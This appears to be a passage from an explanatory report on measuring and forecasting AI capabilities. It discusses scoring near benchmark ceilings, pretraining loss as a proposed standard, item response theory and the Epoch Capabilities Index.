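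Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They tested five model families with up to 13 billion parameters on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated the correlation between score and training compute for each question. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they scored models by the log-probability of the correct option, but for only about 40% when they used that option's share of the total probability given to all the options. Switching from the share to the Brier score changed little, while switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. This ranking of the measures held in at least 82% of the combinations they checked.

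A forecaster therefore has to predict how much probability the model will assign to the wrong options as well as to the right one. Nobody has established a scaling law for the wrong options, although Schaeffer and colleagues think one may be possible. The problem is less severe for a whole benchmark than for one question, because averaging over hundreds of questions cancels many of the fluctuations. Their result also concerns questions with a fixed list of options, whereas an open-ended question has no short list of alternatives to normalize over.

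On a saturated benchmark, converting log-probabilities to accuracy loses the most information. Once every model gets a question right, accuracy on it is constant and can't correlate with compute, although the log-probability of the right answer may still be rising.

### What the probabilities show near the ceiling

Suppose four models all answer a two-option question correctly, but with different degrees of confidence.

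| Share given to the right option | Accuracy | Brier score | Loss on the answer | Log-odds of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 100% | 0.000002 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

The Brier score, loss on the answer and log-odds can separate these models, although accuracy can't. The Brier score approaches its limit of zero fastest, shrinking a hundredfold each time the probability assigned to wrong answers shrinks tenfold. Loss on the answer also approaches zero but shrinks only tenfold, while the log-odds have no limit.

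Finer measures are also more sensitive to wrong answer keys. Suppose 2% of the keys on a two-option benchmark are wrong, and one model gives 99% to the correct option on every question while a better model gives 99.9%. Both have an accuracy of 98%, but the better model's average log loss is 36% higher (0.139 against 0.102). Its extra confidence lowers the loss slightly on each correctly keyed question and raises it much more on each miskeyed one. The Brier score differs little between the two models (0.0399 for the better one against 0.0394) because it caps the penalty for a single question at 2. Finer measures can therefore rank strong models in the wrong order on a benchmark whose key has not been audited.

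Outsiders can use these measures only if a developer releases the probabilities. The measures are also less informative for models that reason before they answer, because the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes its final line. The probability the model gives to that line is therefore a poor indicator of whether another attempt would have reached the same answer.

### Success on every try

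Running the same question several times avoids both difficulties. Researchers can give a model credit only if it succeeds on all k tries. If its chance of success on one try is p, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding on all k is p^k.

On the invented benchmark from the earlier sections, whose questions are equally difficult, the models trained with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP score 88%, 98.2% and 99.75% on a single try. When a model must succeed on all eight tries at a question, they score 36%, 86% and 98%. The gap between the two strongest grows from less than two points to about twelve, but the model trained with 10²³ FLOP drops from 50% to 0.4%, which leaves little room to distinguish weaker models.

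The accuracy formula that Fogelson and colleagues derived gives the size of this shift. They treat an answer of T tokens as T successes in a row, so eight tries are equivalent to one answer eight times as long. A longer answer moves the curve towards more compute without changing its shape. Here it moves by a factor of about 730,000, because the removable loss must halve three times.

Real questions differ in difficulty, and this can remove the benefit entirely. A model that always solves 98% of the questions and never solves the remaining 2% scores 98% however many successful tries are required. GPT-5 Pro's two runs on the old FrontierMath Tier 4 fall between this case and one in which all problems are equally hard. The model solved six of the 48 problems in each run, and four of them were the same in both. It therefore scores 8% when it must succeed on both tries, compared with 12.5% on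 one. If all 48 problems had been equally hard for it, the expected score for both tries would have been below 2%.

Requiring a model to pass all k tries also reduces credit for lucky guesses on faulty questions. A question that a model passes half the time by chance contributes almost nothing when eight passes are required. This method takes k times as many tries, which is a serious burden when each one takes hours.

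### Log-odds and the whole training run

An analyst can calculate the log-odds of accuracy from a published score, without extra runs. Log-odds therefore contain no new information and are still imprecise near the ceiling, but they give a simpler curve. If they rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the odds of success follow a power law in compute. On the invented benchmark, ten times the compute always multiplies the odds by 7.4.

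More data can come from within each training run. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, combine the power law for final loss with a second regularity. When researchers rescale the loss curves of differently sized models by progress and final loss, the curves nearly coincide. Together these give a forecast for any moment of a run:

M(x) = (1 − Φ(x)) · M₀ + Φ(x) · g

M is the measure, x is the fraction of training completed and Φ is the shared curve. M₀ is a fitted offset, and g is the value an ordinary scaling relationship predicts for the end of training. Bu and colleagues used models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training.

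They apply the same formula to more than twenty language and vision measures, including accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short description. Every saved copy of a half-trained model then helps determine the curve, which makes the small models much more informative. But the analyst still has to choose g. For accuracy, g needs a ceiling, and low scores from the middle of a run are no better for estimating that ceiling than low scores from the end.

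### Sudden jumps in ability

An earlier dispute was about the choice of measure. Between 2020 and 2022, several teams reported what they called emergent abilities, which seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer and others replied that all-or-nothing scoring and tests with too few questions could produce such jumps.

For example, if an answer is ten tokens long, raising the chance of getting each token right from 50% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% raises the chance of getting all ten right from 0.1% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 90%. The share of correct tokens improves gradually, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time would have about a 91% chance of scoring zero, so the test would probably not detect its small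 ability.

Some tasks are all-or-nothing. Nine correct characters won't open a lock with a ten-character password, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For these tasks, the jump in fully correct answers is what matters in practice, and a curve of single-token results, which rises gradually, would understate it.

Both arguments hold, because the two measures have different uses. A token-level measure can give early warning of a jump, and the all-or-nothing score shows when it has happened. The warning may still be imprecise. For an answer 100 tokens long, a success rate of 99% per token gives 37% fully correct answers and a rate of 99.5% gives 61%, so an error of half a percentage point in the token-level forecast becomes an error of 24 points in the share of correct answers.

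Later work also reduced the hope that a smoother measure would make abilities predictable. The Brier score had made some jumps disappear, but Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that it did not restore the link between scores and compute once the wrong answer options had weakened it. They also cite Du and colleagues, who claimed that same year that task performance becomes predictable only after pretraining loss falls below a certain level.

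### Whether small developers catch up

As described earlier, Fogelson and colleagues found that a richer developer's lead must vanish on any bounded measure. This applies to loss as well as accuracy, because loss can't fall below its irreducible part. They call measures on which the lead vanishes "meek" and those on which it lasts "mighty".

Suppose two developers start with the same removable loss of 0.4. The leader's effective compute, which includes gains from better chips and methods, grows 90-fold in each period. The follower's grows about 9.5-fold, the square root of 90. The leader then halves its removable loss every period, and the follower every two periods.

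| Periods | Leader's removable loss | Follower's removable loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 16 |

The difference grows once and then keeps shrinking, while the ratio keeps doubling. At low error rates, the ratio is also roughly the number of mistakes the follower's model makes for each mistake the leader's makes. After eight periods, someone who needs a short answer to be right 97% of the time could use either model, but someone who runs a million such tasks a day and must repair every failure would still pay a lot for the leader's.

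A measure without an upper bound is mighty only if it also grows fast enough. Fogelson and colleagues show that, for measures that grow reasonably regularly, the dividing line is log log C. If both developers' compute grows exponentially, the logarithm of the leader's compute approaches a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the follower's. Taking the logarithm again turns that multiple into a fixed difference, so the lead neither grows nor disappears. The lead does disappear on measures that grow more slowly than log log C.

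The appropriate measure depends on what people value. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. The first checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time, so better models soon make little difference. The second wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and keeps benefiting from larger models. The same reasoning applies to harm. If the frequency of misbehaviour on a safety benchmark halves every year while the damage from each instance triples, the benchmark score improves but the expected damage grows by half every year.

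### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is an attractive measure when benchmarks saturate quickly, because it needs no answer key and even the best models are still improving on it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal figures and proposed that developers adopt pretraining loss as a shared standard (Pachocki, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

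Pachocki's case starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A program that predicts which tokens are likely can give them short codes, and dividing its loss by 0.693 gives the average code length in bits per token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to 1.30 bits per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI has released, has a loss of 0.761, or 1.10 bits. This small difference compounds over many tokens. If both figures count tokens in the same way, the newer model gives a typical passage of 100 tokens about 1.6 million times the probability that the older one does.

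GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss then changed very little for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was close to GPT-4 and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and went down to 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732 in November. OpenAI reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at around 0.76 and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) interprets the curve as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining still yields gains.

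METR's finding of a sevenfold acceleration comes from fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Cotra and colleagues leave the unreleased model out of the fit, so the break doesn't depend on it. But the break does depend on averaging over the earlier years, because the earlier slope of 0.022 a year combines a drop of about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a long period in which loss hardly moved. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is less than twice the slope before the break.

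That fits an objection in *gw's Shortform* (2026), where the LessWrong user gw thinks public information largely explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing capacity it already had. The curve would be steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should become less steep afterwards. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact.

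Some of the acceleration could also come from the test itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of held-back code is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens probably isn't the cause, because it came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, long before the break.

Anthropic's figures are a partial check because they come from a different company and different text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology press report on Kaplan's charts, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The later rate is about 2.4 times the earlier one, partly because an unreleased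 model is being compared with released ones. Loss seems to be falling faster at both companies, but the factor of seven looks specific to OpenAI.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the unit. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no measure of general ability, including log-loss, has intervals with a natural meaning. Changes in loss are hard to interpret because the lowest possible loss is unknown. If it is 0.40 on OpenAI's code, the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra removed 29% of the reducible loss. If it is 0.65, the fall removed 57%. At 90 times the compute for each halving of the reducible loss, a 29% reduction corresponds to about 9 times the compute and a 57% reduction to about 250 times.

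Estimates of the figure of 90 also vary from study to study. In one of the fits by Bu and colleagues, the removable loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.091, so halving it would take about 2,000 times as much compute. Their text, models and estimate of the floor all differ from those used for the older figure. An unknown floor therefore causes the same problem for loss as an unknown ceiling does for accuracy, even though loss is still falling.

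### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan replied in December 2026 with a comparison of loss and AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one ability score. 机器之心 gives these values from the charts:

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
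| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

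Losses are comparable only within one company, because each developer used its own code and units. The AECI scores are easier to compare across companies, but not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

From GPT-4o to o3, ability rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. The three Claude Sonnet models gained more than ten points with no visible change in loss. GPT-4.5 had clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

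Loss misses this gain because it measures only how well the raw model, before reinforcement learning, predicts the next token immediately. Suppose a raw model gives the correct result of a long calculation a probability of 1% when it has to answer at once, and a trained version reaches 80% after writing out a thousand tokens of working. The benchmark score includes this improvement, but the loss still reflects only the 1%. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

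Loss is still informative when post-training is similar. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answered without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored ten points higher. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A model that predicts text well is likely to have at least a certain level of ability, and post-training can add a great deal more.

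Even among recent Claude models, loss doesn't convert to AECI at a fixed rate. Loss fell by 0.002 and AECI rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, while loss fell by 0.011 and AECI rose by 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Rounding makes the first ratio unreliable, but it can't account for a difference this large.

This may help to explain why progress in ability scores did not speed up as much as progress in OpenAI's loss in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a more specific explanation, which METR researchers proposed on 5 December. Their hypothesis is that models differ in how well they turn additional output into better results, which would affect benchmark scores but not loss. METR published it in a research note that has had less review than its usual reports.

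### The choice of text and tokens

A model's loss depends on the text used to test it. OpenAI and Anthropic both measured loss on their own code, so a developer that adds more code to its training data would probably improve more on this measure than on loss measured on, say, medical writing. Lourie and colleagues found with smaller models that changing the test text can even reverse which training data looks better. One advantage of private code is that outsiders' models are unlikely to have seen it. But if AI tools wrote part of it, it may be unusually easy for later models from the same company to predict, which would lower their loss without any general gain in ability.

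Loss per token also depends on the length of a model's tokens. A loss of 0.9 per token is 0.225 per character if the average token has four characters, and 0.18 if it has five. Two models could therefore predict the same page equally well and have different losses per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set for all the leading developers.

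Even on a shared test set, not every model's loss would be comparable. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give some tokens in the test text a probability of zero, and a single such token makes the average loss infinite. More realistic choices can distort loss in the same way, but less severely. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, include a different schedule for reducing the size of training updates near the end of pretraining, additional training goals, and test documents in an unfamiliar format. Each can raise the measured loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning. This matters most if limits on development are based on loss, because a developer would then have a reason to make its loss look worse. Customers never see the loss, so doing this would cause the company almost no harm.

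## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Pretraining loss keeps falling after benchmarks saturate, but it doesn't capture most of the gains from post-training. Benchmark scores include those gains, so some researchers try to avoid saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale with a wider range. Easy benchmarks distinguish between weak models, and hard ones between strong models. Comparing the scores of models tested on both shows how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty.

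### Item response theory

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Item response theory treats each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty as unknown numbers on the same scale, and estimates them together from the answers. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the two:

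chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A common extension multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope for each question, because some questions separate strong from weak test takers more sharply than others.

Ho, Denain and colleagues applied the extended formula to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

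score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

The log-odds of model m's score on every benchmark b rise linearly with the model's ability, C_m. The slope of that line is α_b, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty.

The slope depends mainly on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is very sensitive, but only over a narrow range of ability. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range, but its results are noisier because there are few questions at each level.

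Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best models would make that gain in eleven months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. This fits with Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, which observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

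### Two benchmarks and three models

Suppose three models take an easy benchmark and a hard one.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Log-odds on easy | Log-odds on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 0 | −2 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| C | 98% | 88% | 4 | 2 |

Every model's log-odds are two lower on the hard benchmark than on the easy one. The constant gap means the slopes are equal, and the analyst can set both to 1. Scores depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the analyst can also set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0, which puts the hard one at 2. The abilities of the three models are then 0, 2 and 4, whichever column of scores is used to calculate them. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, its scores would have been 2%, 50% and 98%.

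Model C leads model B by 10 points on the easy benchmark and by 38 on the hard one. If each benchmark has 200 questions of known difficulty, the easy benchmark alone would estimate C's ability with a standard error of 0.53. Adding the hard benchmark lowers the error to 0.20, and the hard benchmark then supplies 86% of the combined information. For model A, the easy benchmark supplies 70%. The easy benchmark's weight in the estimate shrinks as models approach its ceiling, so nobody has to decide when to retire it.

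A fourth model with an ability of 6 would score 99.75% and 98%, so the analyst would soon need a third, harder benchmark. Models B and C could link the new benchmark to the other two. A chain of such links can connect models that have no benchmark in common.

### When nothing links the benchmarks

Now suppose that model A took only the easy benchmark, while B and C took only the hard one. The analyst can set the hard benchmark's difficulty to any value D and still fit the scores perfectly by giving A, B and C abilities of 0, D and D + 2. Model B is then better than A if D is 2, but much worse if D is −5. The scores still show that C is two units above B, but not how either compares with A.

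A model tested on both benchmarks can't establish how much they differ in difficulty if one of its scores is at the floor or the ceiling. Suppose model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark and gets none of 200 questions right on a very hard one. Its true success rate on the hard benchmark is probably below 1.5%, which makes that benchmark at least 4.2 units harder but sets no upper limit on the difference. A perfect score on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one would give the same lower limit and no upper limit. To link two benchmarks, an analyst needs at least one model with usable scores on both, or at least two if the slopes are unknown.

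Real data contain far fewer links than the example. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with three or fewer scores. They think their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most scores were close to the floor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The formula fixes neither a zero nor a unit, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, puts the same two models at 130 and 150, so one of the paper's units is roughly 24 ECI points. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios of ECI scores are not meaningful, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

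By June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The calculation uses only their scores and assumes nothing about a model's compute, release date or developer, so any rise in ability with compute or over time comes from the scores. The current version estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a range of plausible values for each.

To handle the ends of the scale, Epoch AI replaces scores of 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9%, and includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Saturated benchmarks stay in the data but hardly affect the ranking of the strongest models, because scores near the ceiling give less precise estimates of ability. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and noise of ten percentage points at a score of 50%, the uncertainty in ability is about 4 ECI points at that score and about 14 at a score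 of 98%.

ECI has no maximum in theory, but it needs benchmarks that the best models have not saturated. A model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would get no ECI. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less than 1.5 points behind, well within that interval. The interval for o3, a model from 2025, is half as wide. One reason is that o3's score is closer to GPT-5's, which has no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixed it at 150. A shortage of hard benchmarks probably also widens the interval for Claude Fable 5.

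AECI, Anthropic's internal version, gives similar results for older models. The table compares it with Epoch AI's scores, using the AECI values reported earlier.

| Model | ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 140.5 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 149 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 169.9 |

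AECI and Epoch AI's index agree to within two points up to o3, but AECI scores Claude Fable 5 more than seven points higher, outside Epoch AI's interval. Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration, which would raise their scores. A different set of hard benchmarks could also widen the gaps between scores at the top of the scale. A limit set at 170 on one index therefore can't be applied to the other.

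### Faster progress since 2024

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models had risen by 0.55 units (about 13 ECI points) a year since 2023, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units. However, the pace changed during that time. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the 17 models that had set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, progress was 8.3 points a year (90% interval 6 to 11) before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year (13 to 18) after it. The date of the change is much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

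Using the data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to other models. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already almost five points above the other line, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

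In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI also checked whether other measures showed the same acceleration. It used ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML v2. For each measure, it fitted the early data with eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It then checked each curve's predictions for the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process.

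Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact pattern of growth remains uncertain.

On WeirdML, a single straight line worked best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

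The three positive results are not independent, because the mathematics index and ECI share several benchmarks and all three measures lean towards mathematics and programming. Those fields are especially suitable for reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much in other fields.

False alarms are also common with this kind of analysis. When Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results for models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they estimated that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just below their threshold of 2. A new way of training models came into use at about the same time, which strengthens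 the case that the acceleration was real.

### What the scale implies about training methods

Because ECI makes no assumptions about compute, researchers can use it to study how compute affects ability. Ho and colleagues use a straight line:

C = k · ln F + b

C is ability and F is training compute. The slope k measures how much ability increases with compute, and b is higher when better methods produce more ability from the same compute. Models in one family share a training recipe, so they should all have the same b, and comparing their ability and compute should give k.

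Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

By this estimate, better methods account for slightly more than half of the yearly gain of 0.55 units.

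The factor of six is very uncertain (the range is 1 to 50) because it is as sensitive to the slope as compute-equivalent gains are. k is 0.20 for LLaMA 2, which gives a factor of 4, and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, which gives a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 gained so little from compute. These families are also much weaker than the models whose progress the formula is supposed to explain. Their ECI scores run from about 96 to 129, and k may differ at 150.

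The direct search for models that matched an earlier model's ability with less compute found that efficiency grew by a factor of between 2 and 400 per year, with a median of about 10. Ho and colleagues trust this method less because it depends on so few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that improvement were repeated every month, efficiency would grow by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

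### Observational scaling laws

An earlier paper, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), also combined benchmarks to relate ability to compute. Few research groups can afford to train a series of models, and most public families have only three to five sizes, so the researchers collected scores for 77 existing models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks.

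They used principal component analysis, a way of finding the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One sum, roughly a general average, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. These sums then replaced compute as the measure of scale:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

log-odds of an error on a new task = β · S + α

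In these formulas, C is training compute and S is the set of abilities. The constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to each model family f, while β and α are the same for all families. Some families get more ability than others from the same compute, but two models with the same S should do equally well on the new task. An analyst can therefore fit one curve to models from many families, even if their training compute is unknown.

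Within each model family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They found that forecasting performance on a new task usually requires testing only 10 to 20 models.

But S is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so it saturates when they do. Once a model scored 100% on all eight benchmarks, no later model could get a higher S. In 2024 this mattered little for most open models. An item response scale can avoid the problem because analysts can keep adding harder benchmarks to it.

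### Item response scaling laws

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, combine the two ideas and work with individual questions instead of whole benchmarks:

θ = a · log C + b

score = average over all questions j of σ(d_j · (θ − z_j))

θ is the model's ability, and a and b are fitted constants. Each question has its own difficulty z_j and slope d_j. Researchers who already know these can estimate a new model's ability from a few well-chosen questions and then calculate its expected score on all the others.

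Truong and colleagues tested this on the practical problem of predicting, from experiments on smaller models, which of 25 mixtures of training data would produce the best model with a billion parameters. Their data covered 6,612 saved copies of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They used five of the mixtures to estimate the difficulties and slopes of the questions. For the other 20, they used only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each one to be as informative as possible given the answers so far.

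They also used the probability a model gave to the right option, instead of recording only whether its answer was right or wrong. In a simulation with equal slopes, these probabilities from two models were enough to estimate the difficulty of 100 questions accurately, while right-or-wrong answers required at least 64 models for the same accuracy.

The new method matched the best older method on three benchmarks, including MMLU, and ranked the mixtures more accurately than the alternatives on four others, including CommonsenseQA, on which Lourie and colleagues had found erratic trends. The method failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute these failures to the benchmarks' questions varying too little in difficulty and slope. But equal difficulty should help when it is close to the models' ability, so a more likely cause is that these questions barely distinguish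 between small models.

Truong and colleagues report a saving of 99.9% of the questions, which is right if a model answers 50 questions in total. If it answers 50 on each of ten benchmarks, or 500 in total, the saving is 98.7%. Neither figure includes the models that answered every question so that the researchers could estimate the questions' difficulty. About a fifth of the models did this, so the saving over the whole study was closer to 79%. The larger figures apply to later studies that can reuse the difficulty estimates.

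Ability estimated from easy questions also predicted results on hard ones. Truong and colleagues forecast results on the harder half of each benchmark from the easier half, and results on ARC Challenge from ARC Easy. The predicted curves were close to the real ones. Such forecasts would be useful when a benchmark is near saturation. However, the difficulty of the hard questions was estimated from models that had already answered them, so the method can't forecast scores on a benchmark that no model has taken. The training-compute study also did not include models large enough to test the method near the maximum score.

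In a smaller experiment with 12 models and 120 questions, Truong and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly at least once in k attempts. They used 50 attempts per question instead of as many as 2,500. Their estimates were more accurate than the traditional ones for nearly every model and benchmark, but they call this evidence preliminary.

### Where the unit comes from

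According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, ECI is a linear scale, so in theory a gain of ten points is equally impressive at 100 and at 140. Benchmark scores can't establish this. If A = e^C and B = e^D, the formula with a slope of 1 becomes

score = A / (A + B)

The rescaled version predicts exactly the same scores as the original, but the abilities of the three models in the earlier example change from 0, 2 and 4 to 1, 7.4 and 55. Progress that is linear on the original scale is exponential on the new one, and no benchmark result could show which scale is right.

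The S-shaped curve is also a choice. Ho and colleagues tried replacing it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data equally well but can change how large the gaps between models look. In the example, a fourth model, D, with an ability of 6 on the original scale would score 98% on the hard benchmark. The steps from A to B, B to C and C to D are equal with the S-shaped curve, but with the straight line they are 38, 38 and 10 points, so the last step looks only about a quarter as large as the others.

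If the analyst adds a third benchmark, on which C scores 50% and D scores 88%, the last step is worth 38 points with the straight line too, and the two methods agree again. The choice of curve therefore matters little where several benchmarks give scores in the middle of their range. It matters most for the strongest models, because few benchmarks still give them mid-range scores.

A changing mix of benchmarks is harder to correct for. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, the skills developers were training reasoning models to have. As these benchmarks make up more of the upper part of the scale, "ability" increasingly means ability at such tasks. Reasoning models would then climb faster than on the older mix, and some of the acceleration in 2024 could come from the scale itself. WeirdML, which has a fixed set of tasks, showed no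 acceleration, which is consistent with both this explanation and Epoch AI's.

One reply is to convert points into something with a meaning outside the scale, such as compute. Using the average slope k for the three LLaMA families, a gain of 14 ECI points a year is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 33 every year. The steepest of the three slopes gives a factor of about 19 and the flattest about 130. These figures don't depend on the size of an ECI point, but they assume that a given increase in compute adds the same number of points everywhere on the scale. Ranking models or predicting their scores on particular benchmarks doesn't require this assumption.

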